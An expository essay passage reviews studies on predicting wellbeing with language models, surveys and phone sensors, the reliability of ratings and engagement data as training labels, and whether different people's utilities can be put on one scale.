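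In one small study, language models tracked daily happiness from work diaries much better for some employees than for others. *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees* (Hayashi, Ito and colleagues, 2026) used diaries from staff at two Japanese companies, who wrote about three lines a day on any subject and rated that day's happiness from 0 to 10. The researchers trained a BERT model on 92 people at one company and tested it on 11 at the other. They also tried a small Japanese version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without training it on diaries. Over six months, the correlation between each person's ratings and the model's estimates ranged from −0.06 to 0.65 for BERT and from −0.05 to 0.81 for Llama, with average errors of 1.52 and 1.71 points. The employee with the negative correlations often used the phrase "A nice day that...", whatever the day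 had been like. Eleven people are too few to show how common such cases are.

### What circumstances reveal

A council could try to predict residents' wellbeing from what it already knows about them, without asking them anything. Oparina and colleagues tested how well such predictions work, using data on more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States between 2010 and 2018. Their standard set of variables covered age, sex, health, income, marital status, work, housing and similar facts. The full set added almost everything else in each survey, about 450 variables in Germany and Britain and 67 in the United States, but left out direct questions about wellbeing and mental health. The researchers compared linear regression with gradient boosting, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained every model on 80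 per cent of the people and tested it on the rest, since a model with hundreds of variables can closely fit the people it was trained on without predicting well for others.

| R² on unseen people | Standard variables, regression | Standard variables, boosting | All variables, regression | All variables, boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Britain | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
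| United States | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

More information helped much more than a better algorithm. Boosting added at most 0.03 to R², while the full set of variables roughly doubled it. Neural networks typically did no better than regression in preliminary tests. An R² of about 0.3 seems to be the most that models can reach with these surveys, about half of the 0.59 that is predictable in principle. The 0.3 also relies partly on answers that are close to the feelings being predicted. In Britain, two of the three most useful variables were how much people worry and how relaxed they feel, both classed as personality in the survey.

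Some of the missing half must come from things that questionnaires rarely record. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) mentions divorce, bereavement and trauma. Predicting whether such events will happen is a different problem from estimating how satisfied someone is afterwards.

### Language models with a profile to read

Large language models may offer a shortcut, since they were trained on a great deal of writing about what makes people happy. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested this on 64,000 World Values Survey respondents, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. They wrote each person's answers on 46 subjects into a short profile and asked four models from 2024 or early 2025 to estimate that person's life satisfaction. Two of the models, Gemma 3 27B and LLaMA 3.3 70B, have downloadable weights, and the other two were Claude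 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

The average error was 1.57 points for GPT and LLaMA and 1.80 for Gemma, the worst of the four. Linear regression had an average error of 1.37, but it was trained on the life satisfaction of other people in the same survey, and the language models had seen none of those answers. Where a survey exists, linear regression trained on it predicts life satisfaction more accurately than these models do from general knowledge.

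The language models also underestimated the differences between countries. After adjustment for personal circumstances, countries' life satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. The models put nearly all countries within half a point of the United States. They missed the unusually high satisfaction reported in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and most of the low satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. They also gave too much weight to education and too little to income and a sense of freedom.

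Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this partly to training text that comes mostly from rich countries, and partly to the models' reliance on similar wording. To test the second idea, they gave the models invented research findings in which, for example, hearing unicorn voices and having a dinosaur companion affected life satisfaction in opposite directions. They then asked about five intermediate cases that the findings had not covered. Predictions from GPT, Gemma and LLaMA changed smoothly between the two extremes, while Claude's barely changed. The smooth change is weak evidence of a fault, since a sensible person with no other information would probably interpolate too. In a more practical test, they told Claude that life satisfaction in sub-Saharan Africa is usually lower than elsewhere. This reduced its errors there but also changed its predictions for Latin America.

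Newer models get some of the broad patterns right. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026) had six of them predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 people from 66 countries in the same survey. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Plus. In the survey, average life satisfaction rises by 0.22 points with each step up a ten-step income scale, and in the models' predictions it rises by 0.24 to 0.28. Life satisfaction also varies more among people on low incomes than among people on high incomes, and all six models reproduced this.

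However, the predictions were too similar to each other. Within income groups, the spread of predicted ratings was 24 per cent smaller than the real spread for Gemini and 53 to 60 per cent smaller for the other five. Powdthavee found that regressions fitted to the real answers shrink the spread too, and there is a mathematical reason for this. The best prediction for someone is the average rating of everyone with the same profile, and averages vary less than individuals. For such predictions,

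spread of predictions = √R² × spread of ratings

With an R² of 0.3, ideal predictions would have only 55 per cent of the real spread, so spread alone doesn't prove that a model is good or bad. Gemini kept 76 per cent of the spread, which would be ideal only if its R² were 0.57. That is almost the ceiling for life satisfaction, so some of the extra spread is probably error. These comparisons concern groups and don't show whether the new models predict individuals as well as regression does.

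### What phones and watches add

Tracking mood from a phone would be the most useful of the three, since it needs no questions and could run all day, but it is also where a high R² is most misleading. Suppose Asha's mood usually sits around 6 and Tom's around 3. A model that has learned only whose phone is whose will account for much of the variation in their pooled ratings, yet it cannot predict whether Tom is having a good day. To find out what the phone data adds, researchers have to compare the model's predictions with each person's average earlier rating. One of the Japanese diarists rated every day an 8, so that person's average would have predicted every rating correctly, while the language models' estimates went up and down.

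The utilitarian sum gives another reason to use this baseline. Adding the same amount to Tom's wellbeing under every option doesn't affect the council's choice, so the council only needs to know how far each option would move him from his usual mood. His average contains no information about that.

*Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* (Zhu, Yang and Thompson, 2026) reports the comparison for 133 adults in and around St. Louis. For two weeks, participants rated four positive and four negative feelings five times a day, while an app recorded their location, calls and screen use. The researchers kept each person's last four reports for testing. Their fullest model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), combined phone data with the person's identity and past moods.

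In *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026) did much the same with 242 outpatients in Berlin who had depression, anxiety or related disorders. They collected 19,792 ratings of negative mood, along with heart rate, steps and location from a watch and phone. Their best model combined a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, with a separate baseline for each person.

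| R² on later ratings from the same people | Own average | Personal and sensor data | Sensor data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative mood, Zhu and colleagues | 40.2% | 45.2% | 4.6% |
| Positive mood, Zhu and colleagues | 36.1% | 32.5% | 10.8% |
| Negative mood, Hammelrath and colleagues | 51.2% | 52.0% | 1.2% |

Nearly all of the model's predictive accuracy comes from the person's own average mood. In St. Louis, the full model explained about 8 per cent of the variation in negative mood that the average had missed, and in Berlin it explained less than 2 per cent. It predicted positive mood no better than the average did, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure pleasure as well as distress.

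Even the gain in St. Louis may be overstated, because Zhu and colleagues tried 12 versions of the full model, with different time windows and location data, and reported the one with the smallest error on the test reports. The average error fell from 0.66 to 0.62 on a 7-point scale. The gain also can't be attributed entirely to phone data, because for negative mood, neither past moods alone nor phone data plus identity did significantly better than the person's own average.

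Models do even worse on people who were not in their training data. When Hammelrath and colleagues tested their models on 24 new patients, R² was around zero or negative unless the patients first supplied some ratings of their own. In *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained models on Apple Watch and iPhone data from 195 people with depression and tested them on 50 others. They measured how often a model ranked a random moment when someone reported a feeling above a random moment when someone did not, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The models scored 57.3 per cent for sadness, 58.6 for feeling energetic and 50.8 for happiness, which is no better than chance. The sadness score rose to 71 per cent when the researchers kept only moments when people were either not at all sad or extremely sad. Watch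 and phone data therefore contain some information about severe distress, but a model using them would still confuse many bad moments with good ones.

### Why averages can be right when individuals are wrong

Averaging weak predictions for individuals can still give good estimates for groups. Suppose a model has an R² of 0.3 and a typical error of 1.7 points per person. If the errors are independent and as often too high as too low, they mostly cancel, and the error in the average for 1,000 people is about 1.7/√1000, or 0.05 points. But errors that people share do not cancel, so if a language model rates everyone in Ethiopia a point too high, its average for a million Ethiopians is also a point too high. Group estimates are therefore safest when researchers have fitted the model to ratings from the same population.

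A circumstance can matter a lot even if R² is low. Suppose 5 per cent of people are unemployed and each is one point less satisfied as a result, on a scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 2. Unemployment then accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in ratings, because most people have a job. A job programme could still do a great deal of good, and a large survey could measure the one-point difference precisely.

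Many political questions are about averages of this kind. The tree-based models of Oparina and colleagues suggest that life satisfaction stops rising with household income at about €50,000 a year in the German data and £40,000 in the British data, after adjusting for household size. The researchers found no such point in the American data, where the top income band began at $100,000. Someone who wants to tax the rich to help the poor can use such a curve without predicting any one person's satisfaction. But they also need to argue that income causes the differences in satisfaction, because the analysis is correlational and richer people differ in other ways.

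A utilitarian sum can be accurate even when the predictions for individuals are not. With equal weights, total utility is the average multiplied by the number of people, so a council comparing two street plans needs only the average change in utility under each. Its predictions for residents such as Asha and Tom can be wrong as long as the errors cancel across the neighbourhood.

Deciding whom to help requires much more accurate predictions. If a model with a typical error of 1.7 predicts a rating of 6 for Tom, there is roughly a one in three chance that his actual rating is below 4.3 or above 7.7. A council that offered support only to residents with low predicted scores would miss many unhappy people. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that both regression and the language models made their largest errors on people who rated their lives 4 or lower, and that this pattern was stronger for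 the language models.

The same difficulty arises if the worse-off get extra weight. If ten residents rate their lives at 3 and ten at 9, a model that predicts 6 for all of them gets the total exactly right. But if the council counts gains double for anyone below 5, the predictions miss all ten residents who qualify. The newer language models that Powdthavee tested generally placed very low satisfaction in the right income groups, but they often misjudged how many people it affected.

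## Do the ratings and choices used as training labels measure wellbeing?

A label is the human answer, such as a rating or a click, that developers train a model to predict. Even a perfect predictor measures wellbeing only as well as its labels do. If a model could predict exactly which number every resident would tick on a life satisfaction questionnaire, a council could stop sending out questionnaires, but it would know no more about residents' wellbeing than it could have learned from the questionnaires. Researchers cannot detect faulty labels from accuracy scores such as R², because they calculate those scores by comparing predictions with more labels of the same kind.

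*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) lists three doubts about ratings: the question may fail to capture wellbeing, a 6 may mean different things to different people, and the step from 2 to 3 may represent a larger or smaller change than the step from 7 to 8. Uneven steps can change which of two groups is ranked as happier.

### Stretching the scale

Suppose the two members of group A both rate their happiness at 5, and the two members of group B rate theirs at 2 and 7. Group A has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. Squaring the ratings keeps them in the same order, since 2, 5 and 7 become 4, 25 and 49, but group B now has the higher average, 26.5 against 25, because the step from 5 to 7 has become bigger than the step from 2 to 5. If feelings really are spaced like that, group B is happier, and nothing in the four answers rules that out. A model trained on the raw ratings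 and a model trained on the squared ratings would rank the groups differently, yet both could predict their own labels as well as the data allow.

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that this problem affects almost every comparison of average happiness. Many surveys offer three answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". Without assumptions about how happiness is distributed, we can be sure group A is happier on average than group B only if nobody in A gives the lowest answer, nobody in B gives the highest, and the share of A who answer "very happy" is at least as large as the share of B who answer "pretty happy". Bond and Lang found no pair of groups in their data that met these conditions.

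Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. The ranking is then safe only if the two curves are equally wide. Otherwise, some exponential stretching reverses it. If happiness h has mean μ and variance σ² in a group, the average of e^(ch) is

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

and a larger c stretches the top of the scale more. Suppose group A has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 1, and group B has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.2. Group A leads for any c below 1, the groups tie at 1, and group B leads above that. Even at the tie, happiness in both groups is less skewed than American incomes, one of the benchmarks that Bond and Lang use.

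They reversed nine well-known findings by stretching the scale in ways like this, including findings on marriage, disability and the dip in happiness in middle age. Some findings took much more stretching than others. In American surveys, average happiness falls slightly as national income rises. Stretching the bottom of the scale with a c of 0.68 removes the fall, but c has to reach 1.87 before happiness shows an even weakly statistically significant rise with income.

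Stretching parts of a rating scale doesn't change which group has the higher median, as long as the ratings stay in the same order, because the person in the middle stays in the middle. But a utilitarian total depends on the average, and stretching the scale can change which group has the higher average.

### How uneven are the steps?

Bond and Lang show that stretching the scale could reverse a result, but not whether anyone uses the scale that way. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, investigated this by comparing people's ratings with what they did next. They used surveys that followed the same people over many years in Germany, Britain and Australia, with about 700,000 observations. People rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, and the surveys recorded whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs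 or went to hospital in the following year. The lower the rating, the more likely the corresponding event was, and in most cases the relationship was close to a straight line.

In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted these events better than a set of facts such as income, employment, marital status and education. The margins were often tiny. For separations in Germany, for example, R² was 0.154 with the rating and 0.151 with the facts. Still, people picking numbers arbitrarily would not produce this pattern. The straight lines are weaker evidence that the steps between ratings are even, because they show this only if the chance of leaving also rises evenly with dissatisfaction. If people put up with a bad job until it becomes unbearable, a straight line would mean that the ratings are unevenly spaced.

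Kaiser and Lepinteur measured the spacing more directly. They define the unevenness of a scale as

C = standard deviation of the steps / largest possible standard deviation of the steps

so that C is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. Squaring a 0 to 10 scale produces steps of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which gives a C of about 0.19. In April 2026 they asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction and then to arrange the numbers 0 to 10 along a line, with distances that matched what they had meant. The average C was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on how the researchers handled careless answers. Over a third of those who passed the attention and comprehension checks said they had meant the steps to be equal. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, mostly gave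 somewhat lower figures.

Kaiser and Lepinteur call this unevenness mild, but it is about as large as the effect of squaring, and the numbers' random starting positions had an average C of only 0.3. In the example of groups A and B, a C of 0.05 is enough to produce a tie, though that example is unusually fragile because group A's lead is small and the groups differ so much in spread.

Published findings are harder to overturn. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced 28,522 estimates from 73 economics papers on wellbeing and calculated how much stretching would reverse each estimate's sign. They could reverse about 60 per cent of the estimates with unlimited stretching, but only about 25 per cent with a C no higher than 0.20. Within that limit, they could reverse almost none of the main results that were originally statistically significant. So ratings are usually a reliable guide to whether something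 makes people better or worse off.

Ratings are much less reliable for judging the size of an effect than its direction. If the steps on the rating scale are equal, data on 1.2 million Americans imply that someone on the median income of $54,000 would need an extra $226,000 a year to make up for being unemployed. If C can be as high as 0.20, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. The council has the same difficulty. It can tell without much help from a survey that traffic is bad for Tom and quiet is good for Asha, but it needs to know which effect is larger, and that depends on the spacing between ratings.

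### Different uses of the same scale

Even if the steps on everyone's scale were equal, Tom might answer 7 and Asha 8 when they feel the same. Bond and Lang rejected the assumption that different groups translate feelings into answers in the same way, in surveys with enough answer options to test it. But their test assumes a particular family of distributions.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, tried to measure the differences with calibration questions, for which the right answer should be the same for everyone. One set shows grey circles and asks how dark each one is, from 0 to 100. Others describe a situation, such as having a good or bad memory, and ask people to rate it. Comparing the answers shows how each person uses the numbers. One person's answers are roughly a straight-line function of another's, so two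 quantities describe the difference between them:

Tom's rating = shift + stretch × Asha's rating

Suppose Asha rates three circles at 20, 50 and 80, and Tom rates them at 35, 50 and 65. Relative to Asha's scale, Tom's has a stretch of 0.5 and a shift of 25. If traffic lowers Tom's life satisfaction rating from 60 to 50, that is equivalent to a fall from 70 to 50 on Asha's scale, which is twice as large. A difference in shift alone would not change the size of the fall.

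Benjamin and colleagues asked 3,358 American online workers 18 calibration questions, some about shapes, such as how dark a circle is, and others about described situations. People who gave higher ratings on the shape questions also rated their own lives slightly higher (a correlation of 0.12). A circle's darkness has nothing to do with happiness, so the most likely explanation is that some people tend to choose higher numbers whatever the question. The correlation was 0.39 for the described situations, but people may have filled in missing details from their own lives. Answers to the calibration questions also varied with age, income, education and religiousness, so a model that predicts life satisfaction from these facts is partly predicting how people use rating scales.

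Adjusting for random response errors and for differences in how people use the rating scale cut the variation in reported wellbeing between people by more than half. The adjustment barely changed how life satisfaction varied with characteristics such as age and income, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. As a check, the researchers applied it to people's ratings of their own height, which then matched their actual height more closely.

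The method assumes that people use the scale for their own lives as they use it for circles and invented situations. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use are common to all kinds of question, so the correction would miss the rest. It is also too noisy to apply to individuals who have answered only a few calibration questions, so the researchers use it to correct averages and correlations instead. Developers can't yet use it to correct individual training labels.

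Rounding causes another error. Some people answer with only a few prominent numbers, such as 0, 5 and 10, and Barrington-Leigh (2024) finds that this habit depends on education and, to a lesser extent, income. As a result, researchers have underestimated the effect of income on life satisfaction, and education has appeared to have little effect or even a negative one. A model trained on these answers would learn the same errors.

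People might also change how they use the scale over time. Prati and Senik (2020), whose work the forum post *Shifts in subjective well being scales* summarises, asked Germans to choose which of nine pictures best showed the course of their life satisfaction. The choices closely matched the ratings people had given over the years. This could be because people remember accurately and keep using the scale in the same way, but it could also be because errors in memory and changes in scale use offset each other.

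### What choices leave out

Records of behaviour avoid rating scales, and companies collect them in enormous numbers. Random slips in people's choices tend to average out, but habit and impulse can push choices the same way every time. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a pantry that restocks itself with whatever its owner eats. The owner has been keeping only a few small bags of crisps in the house to limit the temptation. The software records that the crisps always disappear and orders bigger and bigger bags. It predicts the owner's eating very well, but the owner ends up eating far more crisps than they want to.

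An "inversion problem" is any task where the goal is to learn a mental state but the data record only behaviour. Inferring the mental state from the behaviour requires a theory of how the state produces the behaviour. Similarly, a submarine's sonar measures how long an echo takes to return, and converting that time into a distance requires knowing how fast sound travels through the water.

Their main evidence comes from an audit of Facebook. Its algorithm ranked posts by Black friends lower for white users in the United States, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India. Yet users told researchers they valued these posts as much as posts by friends from their own group. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people consider more deliberately, did not show this bias. In a laboratory version, time pressure made people's choices more biased. The ranking algorithm probably learned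 the bias from quick, automatic clicks.

The argument depends on which choices count. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they deliberated, and they concede that nobody can hope to measure true preferences. A defender of clicks could reply that the desire to eat crisps is as real as the plan to diet, and that people like to say they want worthier things than they enjoy. If utility means pleasure, the plan has no special authority, and what matters is how people feel. Even by that standard, there is evidence against clicks. Kleinberg and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which people became happier after disconnecting from social media.

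### Feeds ranked by engagement and by stated preference

Social media feeds let researchers compare the two kinds of label directly. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American Twitter users. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest, based on predicted behaviour such as replying or lingering, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw these tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

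The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked, even though earlier experiments at Twitter showed that its ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. The algorithm's tweets made readers feel more of all four emotions the researchers asked about: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. So whether the algorithm raises or lowers momentary pleasure depends on how one weighs the extra happiness against the extra distress.

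Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the tweets that each user said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the user's politics. Pandey and Milli point out that users had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from people with opposing politics. Nobody used the third feed, so the study can't show whether it would make people happier over time.

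A later experiment did change what people saw. Northwestern University (2026) reports that researchers assigned 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, to one of three rankings for eight weeks. One ranked posts by engagement, another showed the newest posts first, and the third was designed to diversify the feed. The two alternatives to engagement ranking exposed people to less contentious content and still gave them a positive experience of the platform. The experiment shows that a feed can do without engagement ranking. It did not test whether ranking by stated preferences would be better, because neither alternative ranked posts by what users said they wanted.

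Researchers compared users' feeds on X (formerly Twitter) with the values those users reported on a questionnaire. Stanford University (2026) reports that X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them. The researchers have built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by stated values, but they warn that the resulting feeds could merely echo people's tastes.

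### What more data can fix

It helps to split a label into three parts:

label = wellbeing + shared bias + random error

Random errors in labels, like those in predictions, mostly cancel in a large group, but shared errors remain, so collecting more labels reduces only the random error. A model trained on biased ratings learns the bias along with the wellbeing and still predicts new ratings well, because they contain the same bias.

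Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with baseball. The rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the strikes umpires call form a shorter, wider, irregular oval. A model trained on a million more calls would learn the oval more precisely. Anyone can check the calls against the rule book, but there is no similar standard for checking whether the labels measure Tom's wellbeing.

Researchers also can't safely choose between labels by how predictable they are. Impulsive clicks may follow regular patterns while careful survey answers contain a lot of random error. A model that predicts clicks would then have the higher R², even if the survey answers were closer to what people want.

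Removing a shared bias requires a different kind of evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users what they want on reflection, learning how their answers relate to their behaviour, and applying that relationship to everyone else. If surveys showed that 50-year-olds regret eating crisps and young athletes don't, the pantry could treat the two groups differently without questioning every owner. The survey may have its own problems with spacing, scale use and flattering answers, and any resulting errors would carry over into the correction.

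They also suggest comparing quick behaviour, such as clicking, with more deliberate behaviour, such as reading an article to the end or commenting on it. This could go wrong because an angry person may write a reply with no more reflection than a click, even though replying takes more effort. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, users replied to posts that outraged them, and the algorithm appeared to learn especially strongly from these replies and then showed them more such posts.

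A more ambitious approach would change how people arrive at their answers. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems act as thought partners, helping people work out what they would want after thinking it through. Labels collected this way might be less affected by habit and impulse. But if the same system nudged millions of people in one direction, their labels would share a new bias that collecting more conversations would not remove.

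## Can machine learning put different people's utility on one scale?

Suppose researchers have fixed every fault in the labels, and a model can predict exactly what Ann and Ben would each choose from any set of options, including lotteries. From those choices, the model assigns utilities, in the sense of satisfied preference, to four options.

| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
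| Ben | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Option Y has the highest total, 105 to X's 100. If we multiply all of Ann's numbers by ten, X wins by 1,000 to 150, but none of her choices change. She still ranks the options the same way, and she is still indifferent between Z and a coin toss between X and W, because 500 is halfway between 0 and 1,000. Her random mistakes can't be used to find the right scale either, because she would make the same ones with the larger numbers if her choice consistency (β) were ten times smaller.

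More choice data therefore cannot determine the common unit. Adding people's utilities requires an interpersonal comparison, a claim that a gain to one person is larger or smaller than a gain to another. If we move from Y to X, Ann gains 95 points and Ben loses 100, so X is better only if one of Ann's points is worth more than about 1.05 of Ben's.

### Treating everyone equally, in five ways

One obvious rule, equal range (or the zero-one rule), sets everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Ann and Ben already have the same range, so Y wins. Another rule, equal variance, divides each person's scores by their standard deviation. Ann's is 40.4 and Ben's is 43.3, so one of her points is worth 1.07 of his. X then wins by 2.48 to 2.43.

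*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* compares rules of this kind, mainly for weighing rival moral theories against each other, which is formally the same problem. It tentatively favours equal variance as the best way to give everyone an equal say. But it also quotes Amartya Sen's objection that other rules look just as even-handed as equal range. One such rule sets each person's worst option at 0 and makes their utilities over all the options add up to 1, which equalises how far the average option lies above the worst.

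| What the rule makes equal for everyone | Total for X | Total for Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 1.00 | 1.05 | Y |
| Average minus worst | 2.58 | 4.13 | Y |
| Best minus average | 1.63 | 1.41 | X |
| Standard deviation | 2.48 | 2.43 | X |
| Average gap between two options | 1.74 | 2.09 | Y |

The rules define equal treatment differently, and learning more about Ann and Ben would not settle which definition is right. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by someone who worked on the same project, is more pessimistic and reports that the group found no clearly best rule.

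Under these rules, options that nobody would pick can also change the result. Under equal variance, deleting Z makes Y win instead of X, by 2.23 to 2.17, though neither person's view of X or Y has changed. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example for equal range. Two people's costs are 2 and 4 under one option, 4 and 2 under another, and 3 and 3 under a third. The first two options tie. If the third option's costs change to 1 and 8, the first option wins.

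People can also gain by lying. If Ben pretends to half like Z and scores it at 50, his standard deviation falls to 41.5, each of his points counts for more, and he gets Y. According to the post, every rescaling rule has both weaknesses if it respects unanimous preferences and does not just follow one person's preferences.

One partial remedy is to calculate the range or variance over all the options a person might face, instead of only the few currently available. *Statistical normalization methods* favors this, partly because rules that recalculate the range or variance for each set of options can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. But someone then has to specify which options a person might face and how likely each one is.

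Measuring utility in money can favour the rich, although it seems to avoid these difficulties because a pound is the same object for everyone. If Ann would pay £200 to have X instead of W, and Ben would pay £400 to have Y instead of W, then Y wins, even if Ben offers more only because he is rich.

### A yardstick that fits everyone

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, work out when it is consistent to treat several people's utilities as having a common unit. Their yardstick is a change that one can describe without mentioning anyone's preferences, such as handing over a pound or shifting some probability from one outcome to another. Write φ_t(x) for situation x after t units of this change. The utilities have a common unit if one such change satisfies

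uᵢ(φ_t(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t

for every person i, whatever the starting point. In other words, each step of the yardstick raises everyone's utility by the same amount.

For preferences over lotteries, they show that three well-known ways of combining people's utilities are all sums of this kind and differ only in the yardstick.

The weights in Harsanyi's weighted sum come from the choice of yardstick, which is a change that moves a fixed amount of probability from worse outcomes to better ones. For Ann and Ben, we could choose the change that replaces W with an even chance of X or Y, which is worth 52.5 points to Ann and 50 to Ben. If we count these gains as equal, we divide her scores by 52.5 and his by 50, and Y wins by 2.10 to 1.90. We could equally choose the change that replaces W with a 30 per cent chance of X and a 70 per cent chance of Y. Both of them welcome that change too, but it is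 worth 33.5 points to Ann and 70 to Ben. If we divide by those numbers instead, X wins by 2.99 to 1.58.

Scaling everyone's utility to the same range is the special case in which the yardstick is a shift of probability from the worst outcome to the best, provided everyone agrees which outcomes those are.

The third method, Nash welfare, multiplies people's gains over the worst outcome, which gives the same ranking as adding the logarithms of the gains. It treats a given percentage increase in the probability of every outcome except the worst as equally valuable for each person. A rise in someone's gain from 1 to 2 therefore counts as much as a rise from 50 to 100. Engineers already make this comparison between people on a very large scale when they use a sum of logarithms to share Internet capacity, which they call proportional fairness.

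Caradonna and Raines prove that if people's preferences are varied enough, the only other possible units are mixtures of these. They also prove that a planner who relies only on comparisons in the common unit, and otherwise accepts conditions like Arrow's, has to add up the utilities. They quote Arrow's remark on utilitarianism, "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." Their theorems provide utilities that can be added, and rule out nearly all the arbitrary scales one could otherwise give Ann and Ben. But several units usually remain, and Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between them takes further economic or moral considerations. They don't claim that the resulting numbers match what anyone feels. And if everything that helps one person hurts another, there is no common unit, because no change raises both utilities.

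Money can fail this test. In one of their examples, a government chooses between two taxes, on different goods, that raise the same revenue from three households. An economist converts each household's utility into the income it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be equally well off. Adding these amounts gives a loss of 1.55 for the first tax and 1.31 for the second, so the second looks better. But no yardstick fits the three money measures, so the sum has no consistent unit. One yardstick that fits the households' preferences is an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes. In that unit, the first tax is better, with a loss of 0.65 against 0.88 for the second. This unit is not neutral either, since a 1 per cent loss counts the same for a rich household as for a poor one.

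### Where training chooses the unit

Developers of learning systems seldom discuss yardsticks, but several routine steps in training amount to choosing one.

The first is to leave β out of the Bradley–Terry model. This makes the noise in each person's choices the unit, so people who choose more carefully get more influence. People differ in how finely they tell experiences apart. Zhang, Geng and Hu (2025), in *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity*, analysed scalp recordings of electrical brain activity (EEG) from 633 people and found that how much a person's brain activity varied was related to how well they could distinguish intensities of pain. But someone who can reliably tell two pains apart does not necessarily suffer more from either.

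Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeller's prices by their spread, which is the equal variance rule. Its effect depends on which questions each labeller happens to get. If Ann prices corrections to medical advice at up to $10 and Ben prices corrections to formatting at up to $1, the rule makes fixing a wrong dose count about as much as fixing a misplaced heading.

A routine scaling step can change how much each person's preferences count. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents a person's preferences by the weight they put on each feature of an outcome. It scales the weights so that either the weights or their squares add up to 1. Both scalings give the same ranking for one person, but the choice between them would matter to anyone who added up several people's utilities. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 on two features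 become 0.71 and 0.71 under the second scaling, while weights of 1 and 0 stay the same. Switching from the first scaling to the second would therefore give a person who cares equally about two features 41 per cent more influence relative to a person who cares about only one.

Training one network on everyone's ratings makes a point on the questionnaire the unit of utility. This treats Tom's 7 and Asha's 7 as equal, although people use rating scales differently. The unit is harder to identify for chatbots. Their training compresses many raters' choices into what *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes as "a single, universally applicable scalar reward signal", and no one specifies how much one rater's preferences count against another's. Unusually, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states explicitly that it aims to learn the sum of users' utilities. It cites Harsanyi's theorem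 that social preferences must take this form if they satisfy certain axioms and treat users symmetrically. But even if Ann and Ben are treated symmetrically, someone must still decide which of Ann's possible scales to match with Ben's before their utilities can be added.

### Could a model learn the comparisons people already make?

Harsanyi thought that people compare utilities by empathy. Gandjour (2024) explains in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons* that an observer imagines living Ben's life and takes on Ben's preferences completely. Harsanyi's "similarity postulate" says that the observer's preferences then match Ben's, because people with the same background in the same position would react alike. He added conversion ratios between people's utilities to put them all in one unit. He defended the postulate as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis available, which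 is weaker than showing that it is true.

Machine learning could apply this idea using far more evidence than one observer's imagination. Parents judge which child needs comforting more, and nurses judge which patient is in more distress. A model could learn from millions of such judgments, together with people's writing, heart rates and brain activity, and then apply one standard to everyone. If language, physiology and brain data separately implied the same exchange rate between Ann's points and Ben's, that agreement would be hard to explain unless the rate reflected something real about Ann and Ben.

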